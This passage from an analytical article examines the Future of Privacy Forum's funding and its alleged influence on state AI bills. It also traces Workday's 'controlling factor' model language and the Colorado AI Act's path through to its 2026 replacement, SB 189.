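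Polonetsky answered that over 90% of the Forum's funding came from the private sector. Its members are a large part of that sector. The Forum's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 220 member organizations. The leadership council of its AI center included Senator Maroney and executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday. Private money also includes foundation grants. The grants database Granted AI lists $1 million for general operating support from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's foundation in each of 2023 and 2024.

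Ball noted that nearly all the big technology companies funded the Forum, but said he was not claiming that any of them supported the bills. Companies join the Forum for its legislative tracking and its meetings of privacy executives, so membership alone is poor evidence of what they wanted from state legislators.

ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, which reproduces data from the tax filings of the Forum's main legal entity, gives the entity's 2023 revenue as $9.1 million, 91.7% of it from "contributions". That is close to Polonetsky's figure but doesn't confirm it, because contributions on this tax form include government grants. Impala's *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation*, a summary of the 2024 finances, is better evidence. It puts revenue at $9.9 million and government grants at less than 5% of that, which would be under $500,000.

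Lonsdale's number seems to contradict this. Spread evenly over three years, $5 million is about $1.7 million a year, more than a sixth of the Forum's revenue. The discrepancy is probably because an agency "obligates" money when it commits to a grant, and the recipient may collect it over many years or never collect all of it. Granted AI's total of $12.6 million in federal awards, presumably over a longer period, has the same limitation. Lonsdale's and Polonetsky's numbers could therefore both be right, but "government-funded" is a misleading description of an organization that gets most of its money elsewhere.

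The purpose of the grants matters more. In 2024, the National Science Foundation announced that it and the Department of Energy were funding a research network led by the Forum. The network works on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyze data without exposing the people in it. The announcement linked the project to Biden's executive order on AI, as Lonsdale said, and mentioned the "equitable use of AI" by federal agencies. It did not mention state legislation. The closest it came was a subgroup of regulators who discuss the legal side of these technologies.

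Polonetsky said the Forum had neither sought nor received grants for the working group or any other work on state legislation. That fits the NSF's description. A critic could still object that a grant for one project helps pay for the office and frees up other money, but this is true of any organization that takes research grants and also comments on policy.

The Forum also had a second legal entity, a social-welfare organization, which may lobby more freely than a charity. It reported no expenses in 2023 and about $25,000 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Privacy Forum*, so it can't have paid for a large lobbying campaign.

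### Cruz's letter and the retitled press release

Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky on April 7, 2025. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he asked whether the federal grants had influenced the Forum's work in the states and accused the Forum of hiding its support for Biden's executive order.

He had good evidence that the Forum had rewritten a press release. In February 2024, the Forum announced the grants under a headline about advancing the "White House Executive Order". Cruz cited an archived copy from December 8, 2024. The reference to the order was gone by the time Lonsdale wrote his op-ed two months later. Between those dates, President Trump rescinded the order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants. The page is now titled *FPF Awarded DOE and NSF Grants to Advance Privacy Enhancing Technologies*.

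Cruz also complained that references to equity had disappeared, and a small difference between the two announcements is consistent with that. The NSF's version quotes one of its officials on letting people "benefit equitably" from data analysis, but the Forum's page has the same sentence without "equitably". The word may have been missing from the start, but if the Forum removed it later, it altered a federal official's quotation. Either way, the retitling looks like an attempt to protect the grants under a hostile administration and has no obvious connection to state bills.

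Cruz offered less evidence about the state bills themselves. He cited comments that Tatiana Rice of the Forum had filed on Connecticut's SB 2, and he referred in a footnote to laws "developed with FPF's assistance" in Virginia, Texas and Colorado without saying what the assistance was. The accompanying press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, went further and called the Forum "a key player in the creation" of the Texas bill. It also described that bill as requiring "pre-approval testing" before anyone could use AI. Ball's long and hostile account of the October draft mentions no such requirement. He described assessments that companies would write themselves and keep until the state asked for them.

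Cruz asked the Forum for the names of its registered lobbyists and of everyone who had worked on the grants or with the working group. He also wanted a list of its AI meetings since January 2024, every web page it had changed since the November 2024 election, and its communications about the grants. He set a deadline of April 21. Neither the Forum nor the committee appears to have published a reply, and there is no public sign of any finding or penalty.

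### Polonetsky's defense

The Forum gave its main answer in a statement on February 25, 2025, six weeks before Cruz's letter. In it, Polonetsky denied working to import European-style regulation and agreed with Vance that the European model would not suit the United States. Ball, Lonsdale and Cruz cited no Forum document recommending that states copy the EU act, so his denial stands on the narrow question of intent.

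"Neutral facilitator" is harder to accept as a full description, because the Forum's staff convened the working group but also gave legislators their own expert views. The annual report for 2024 mentions "expert testimony to policymakers on draft legislation", and Rice's comments on Maroney's SB 2 are an example. Lobbyists and consumer advocates also comment on drafts, so this doesn't mean the staff wrote the bills. But people who helped to find speakers for the group were also commenting on its members' bills.

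The Forum could be neutral between one bill and another while still preferring that states legislate in similar ways. Polonetsky argued that the working group could prevent a confusing patchwork of state laws. Around the same time, in *2025 May Be the Year of AI Legislation*, he welcomed lawmakers' work across party lines. Much of the quarrel arose because Ball didn't want these bills to pass at all, and he saw help with making them consistent as help with passing them.

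Polonetsky was most specific about Texas, saying that the Forum had played no role in Capriglione's bill and had taken no position on it, and that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a well-known conservative group. The foundation's involvement makes it harder to see the bill as a left-wing or European import. But the working group did discuss the bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) reported that one of its lawyers had spoken to the group in late January and had been asked to cover the Connecticut and Texas bills. The Forum was still staffing the group then. Capriglione's text was already public, so the session doesn't contradict a denial that the Forum helped draft it. But it does make the denial of "any role" seem too absolute, especially as Capriglione helped choose the group's topics and may have picked up ideas there long before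 the session.

Polonetsky wrote that the Forum withdrew from the group so that misperceptions about the group would not damage the Forum's wider reputation for non-partisan work. Cruz wondered whether the real reason was Trump's order on equity grants. The dates fit both explanations, and the Forum could easily have had both in mind, since it needs the trust of companies, legislators of both parties and federal agencies.

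### What happened to the Virginia and Texas bills

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March. On March 14 Capriglione introduced a much narrower version of his bill. Thierer wrote on March 25 that the veto and the narrower bill could mean the debate was moving in a "more positive, pro-innovation direction".

The narrower Texas bill, HB 149, became law. Morgan Lewis' *Top Data Privacy, AI Developments of 2025* (2025) grouped Texas with Colorado as the only states with comprehensive AI frameworks, but the two laws are very different. The Texas law prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, and an unequal effect is not enough by itself to prove intent. Liability for unintended effects had been one of Ball's main objections to the October draft.

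Cruz wrote his letter after Youngkin's veto and after Capriglione had narrowed his bill, so it can't explain either event. The earlier criticism came soon enough to influence them, but there is little reason to think it was decisive in Virginia, because governors of both parties were already wary of this kind of law. Youngkin objected that the bill would harm innovation. Polis had expressed much the same worry when he signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, and Lamont had threatened to veto Connecticut's bill that month, both well before Ball's first essay.

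The case that critics influenced the legislation is stronger in Texas, though the first round of criticism seems to have achieved little. Capriglione introduced his bill after Ball's October essay, and in February Ball still grouped it with bills that closely resembled Colorado's. The large cuts came in March, after Vance's speech, Lonsdale's op-ed and the Forum's withdrawal, which together would have been hard for a Republican legislator to ignore. Capriglione had also held hearings and heard from businesses in Texas, so the national critics probably contributed to the change but were not its only cause.

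## The charge that industry shaped the bills, and what the texts show

Consumer and civil-liberties groups looked at much the same bills as Ball and Cruz but complained that companies had made them too weak. Their best evidence concerned Workday, whose software large employers use to hire and manage staff. In March 2024 Recorded Future News obtained a model bill that Workday had marked confidential and that some state legislators apparently already had. According to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, central parts of the model bill closely resembled bills that legislators had introduced in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington between January 8 and February 15.

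### The "controlling factor" clause

Workday's text applied only to a tool "specifically developed and marketed", or specifically modified, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. That is the highest of the three thresholds in the Forum's 2024 survey. Bills in at least six states included the clause with slight changes.

Critics objected mainly that companies would apply this test to themselves. If an employer decided that its recruiters, not its ranking software, controlled the choice, it would not have to tell applicants about the software, and applicants would have no reason to suspect there was anything to challenge. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, made this point about notice. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) called the clause "a loophole that swallows the entire law".

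Both also criticized the lack of independent audits. Workday's model instead required impact assessments, which a company can do itself, and Scherer saw an obvious conflict of interest in that. But the threshold for coverage was the more serious problem. If an audit rule applied only to covered tools, an employer could still avoid it by classifying its software as not covered.

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that workers could not sue under the model bill or the state bills based on it. They could still sue under existing law, as Derek Mobley was already doing. Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleged that he had lost out on more than 100 jobs after applying through Workday's hiring software, and Workday said the case had no merit. Venzke's complaint was therefore that the bills created no new right to sue, though applicants who never learn about the software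 can't easily sue under existing law either.

Workday replied that the law should distinguish between software that controls a decision and software that informs a person who remains accountable for it. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance with California's bill. It had taken the same position publicly long before the leak. Workday's *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023) argued that fully automated tools are riskier because they make more decisions, faster, and without human judgment. It opposed mandatory outside audits for the time being because auditors lacked agreed technical standards and binding professional rules.

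The argument about audits had support beyond Workday. The Forum's survey gave a similar reason for caution, though two people from Workday had reviewed a draft of it. Workday could also cite 23 attorneys general who wanted audits to follow common, independent criteria. The argument about human control is weaker because the clause gave nobody outside the company a way to check whether a person was really in control.

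### Workday, the working group and the Forum

There is strong evidence that Workday influenced some of the bills. Maroney told The Record that he had considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Clyde Shavers, a state representative in Washington, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release announcing California's AB 2930 quoted Chandler Morse of Workday, who said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". But Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, where legislators may have copied another state's bill. Lobbying also did not always succeed. In October 2023 Morse urged Maryland legislators to act, but nobody had introduced a bill there by the following March.

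There is less evidence about the working group. A Workday spokesperson confirmed that a second executive had presented the company's vision to the group on March 1, 2024. All six bills already existed by then, so the presentation can't have shaped their original wording. It does show that Workday had access to the legislators. Some critics of industry had access too, since a lawyer from the privacy group EPIC spoke to the working group in January 2025.

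The article did not mention the Forum and described the working group as Maroney's. Because the Forum's staff helped find speakers, they may have been involved in inviting Workday. A Workday executive also served on the leadership council of the Forum's AI center. But neither fact shows that the Forum circulated the model bill or recommended the clause.

### A count of copied sentences

Researchers at the ACLU and Brown University later looked for copying in a much larger set of 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*). They compared these with three model bills: Workday's, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model laws for the states.

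Their software split each text into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. It then scored pairs of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as "highly similar" if at least ten sentences of the model bill scored 80% or more against sentences in the bill.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matching bills were |
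|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York 1, Oklahoma 1, Rhode Island 1, Washington 1 |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, Massachusetts 2, New York 2, Washington 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana 1, North Carolina 1, Texas 1, Utah 1 |

The civil-rights group's model had twelve matches to Workday's nine, though five of those twelve were in Congress. Pham and colleagues suggested that press coverage and advocacy might have contributed to the fall in Workday matches in 2025, but this is little more than a guess because the numbers are small and the data cover only part of the year. The ACLU was also a party to the dispute. It had criticized Workday's model and endorsed a congressional bill that closely follows the Lawyers' Committee's text. However, the same counting rule applied to all three models.

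The results mostly match The Record's list of states, but they add a bill in Oklahoma and leave out Connecticut's SB 2, which missed the threshold. The Record may still have been right about Connecticut, because Pham and colleagues compared only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney had revised SB 2 repeatedly after February.

Colorado is not among the states with matches. Pham and colleagues don't name SB 24-205, but it meets their criteria for dates and keywords, so it was almost certainly in the sample. The lack of a match makes it unlikely that the signed act copied Workday's model wholesale, but it is weak evidence against subtler influence. The software would miss a paraphrase, an abandoned draft or a lobbyist's advice. In bills longer than 5,000 words, it checked only the opening and the passages around certain keywords. It would also miss a bill that borrowed only the "controlling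 factor" clause, because that clause is one sentence and the threshold for a match was ten.

The software can also make the opposite error. If a legislator changed only the word "controlling" to "substantial", the software would still count a match, even though the law would cover many more tools. A match also doesn't show who copied whom. Three of the Workday matches date from 2023, and Pham and colleagues acknowledged that those bills might have influenced Workday's template.

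### How the wording reached Colorado

Rice and colleagues traced "controlling factor" to AB 331, a California bill that Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023) called the bill "author-sponsored", which in California means that it had no official outside sponsor, though outside organizations could still have helped informally. Two months later Workday praised AB 331 as "a promising benchmark" because of its "controlling factor" test. Workday may have found the phrase in the bill and promoted it elsewhere, or it may have suggested the phrase to Bauer-Kahan.

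The later changes are easier to follow, because successive versions of the definition survive.

| Text | Must someone have designed or modified the tool for such decisions? | How much must the AI contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's model bill | Yes ("specifically developed and marketed", or specifically modified) | "The controlling factor" |
| Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 2* (2024) | Yes, in almost the same words | Makes the decision or is "a controlling factor" |
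| Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024) | Yes, but a modification must be intentional and substantial | Makes the decision or is "a controlling factor" |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 as introduced | Yes, in the same words as the substitute | Makes the decision or is "a substantial factor" |
| SB 24-205 as signed | No, only its use "when deployed" matters | Makes the decision or is "a substantial factor" |

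Rice and colleagues credited Connecticut with introducing "substantial factor", which Colorado then adopted. If they are right, Maroney changed the term after the substitute bill and before April 10, 2024, when Rodriguez filed the Colorado bill. Critics were publicly attacking the old term around then, and Maroney had said he was still refining the bill. The published accounts of the drafting do not identify who proposed the new term.

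The definition of a high-risk AI system in the Colorado bill, as introduced, still included the phrase "specifically developed and marketed". The four exemptions from the EU AI Act that Ball later found in Virginia's bill appeared immediately below it. Both groups of critics could therefore have found evidence for their charge in the same definition, which makes it doubtful that any one outside party wrote it.

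The signed act no longer required that a tool be made for the purpose. If an employer pasted résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asked for a ranking, the signed act would have covered it. The introduced bill probably would not have, because nobody had developed or marketed the chatbot for hiring. Legislators also broadened "substantial factor", which the introduced bill had defined as "a key factor" in a person's decision.

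Other amendments favored companies. Legislators dropped the duties on developers of general-purpose models, partly in response to objections at a Senate hearing, according to Byte Back. They also removed essential goods and services from the list of consequential decisions, took enforcement powers away from district attorneys, and moved the start date from July 2025 to February 2026. But developers still had to report discrimination to the attorney general. Industry fought this duty hard, and Connecticut's bill did not include it, as Rice and colleagues noted in their policy brief on the act.

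### Who had a say in the original act

Rice (2024) wrote in *Colorado Makes History with the Nation's First Comprehensive AI Act* that Rodriguez circulated discussion drafts in late fall 2023, then refined them with Maroney in response to comments. According to Rice, IBM, Microsoft, BSA, CDT and Consumer Reports had all reacted positively to the result. CDT's inclusion is notable because Scherer had attacked Workday's clause two months earlier. But a positive reaction doesn't mean CDT was satisfied, given civil society's objections to the "substantial factor" test.

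Other companies were unhappy with the bill. The Consumer Technology Association asked Polis to veto it, as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. A week after the signing, business groups complained in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024) that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed". Lobbyists who want further changes have a reason to say this, but companies were in fact divided. Some large suppliers of business software could accept the act, but many of the companies that would have had to comply with it could not, so industry as a whole did not get the law it wanted.

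The Future of Privacy Forum took some credit for the process. Its *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems* described the act as "informed by" consultations that included a working group "convened by FPF last year", though Rice's article said that Rodriguez and Maroney had convened it. The Forum thus acknowledged that the group mattered, but not that Forum staff proposed any wording. The Forum's policy brief can't have influenced the original text, because it appeared in July 2024, two months after Polis signed the act.

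The Forum had a more formal role in the attempt to revise the act. Colorado's legislature set up a 26-member Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which Rodriguez chaired and Rice joined as a member. In September 2024, Rice gave the task force a presentation on the act and other states' bills. The other members included some of the strongest advocates on each side, among them Scherer, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, and Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

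### From the signing to the replacement

Polis had signed the act "with reservations" and asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect. In the signing letter, which the trade group CDIA quotes, the governor worried about the act's impact on a growing industry and about a patchwork of state rules. Polis also urged legislators to concentrate on intentional discrimination, which would have removed much of the act's force because the act also covered unintended bias.

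Consumer groups tried to push the revision the other way. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates* (2024) describes a December letter in which 13 labor, consumer and civil-rights groups asked legislators to keep the act's main protections. They also wanted legislators to restore provisions on transparency, accountability and enforcement from the original bill.

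Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force did not resolve the dispute. Its members had split into a public-interest camp and a technology-industry camp, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. In the task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), members agreed on a few minor changes but reported "firm disagreement" on issues including the definition of "substantial factor", the duty of care and the small-business exemption.

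Efforts to amend the act failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis called a special session in August, but the competing bills stalled, and days before the session closed Rodriguez proposed postponing the act to June 30, 2026. The governor then convened the Colorado policy work group, which is separate from the multistate working group. Arnold & Porter described the Colorado group's members as industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. ArcaMax identified two of them: Furman, who had also been on the task force, and Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project. The Forum has not claimed to be a member.

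The work group's proposal dropped the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the risk-management program, and relied on existing law to deal with discrimination. In return, people who received an unfavorable decision would get a more detailed right to human review, and companies could not use contracts to shift their liability to others. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* called the proposal "more business friendly" but reported that, according to Polis, consumer advocates had accepted it along with businesses, hospitals and schools.

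Federal pressure may have helped bring them together. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order critical of state laws on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the Colorado AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. The litigation led to a pause in enforcement because the legislature was likely to replace the act. No court had found it unconstitutional. Consumer advocates therefore had to compare the proposal with an act that might never take effect.

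Legislators turned the proposal into SB 189, which Polis signed in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Rodriguez, who wrote the original act, was one of its sponsors. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies 60 days to fix most violations, down from 90 in the proposal, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

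SB 189 also differs from Workday's model bill. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which in the work group's proposal meant that the technology had to be more than a trivial factor. That is a much lower threshold than "controlling factor". The new law also doesn't require impact assessments, which Workday had called the most promising way to hold companies accountable. But a version of the old "developed and marketed" test has returned for developers, who have to supply documentation only if they market or advertise the technology for consequential decisions. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may still have to notify them and offer human review, even if the chatbot's developer doesn't have to give the employer any documentation.

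The attorney general still has to write rules on what "materially influence" means. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026) summarizes the advice the Forum sent on July 13. The Forum asked for definitions, notices and consumer rights that fit with Colorado's privacy law, so that a company could comply with both at once. On the state's new chatbot law, it wanted flexible rules for estimating users' ages, clearer exemptions, and specific protocols for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The summary contains no request to bring back impact assessments or the duty of care. The Forum's advice would make compliance easier for companies, but clearer notices could also help the people who receive them.
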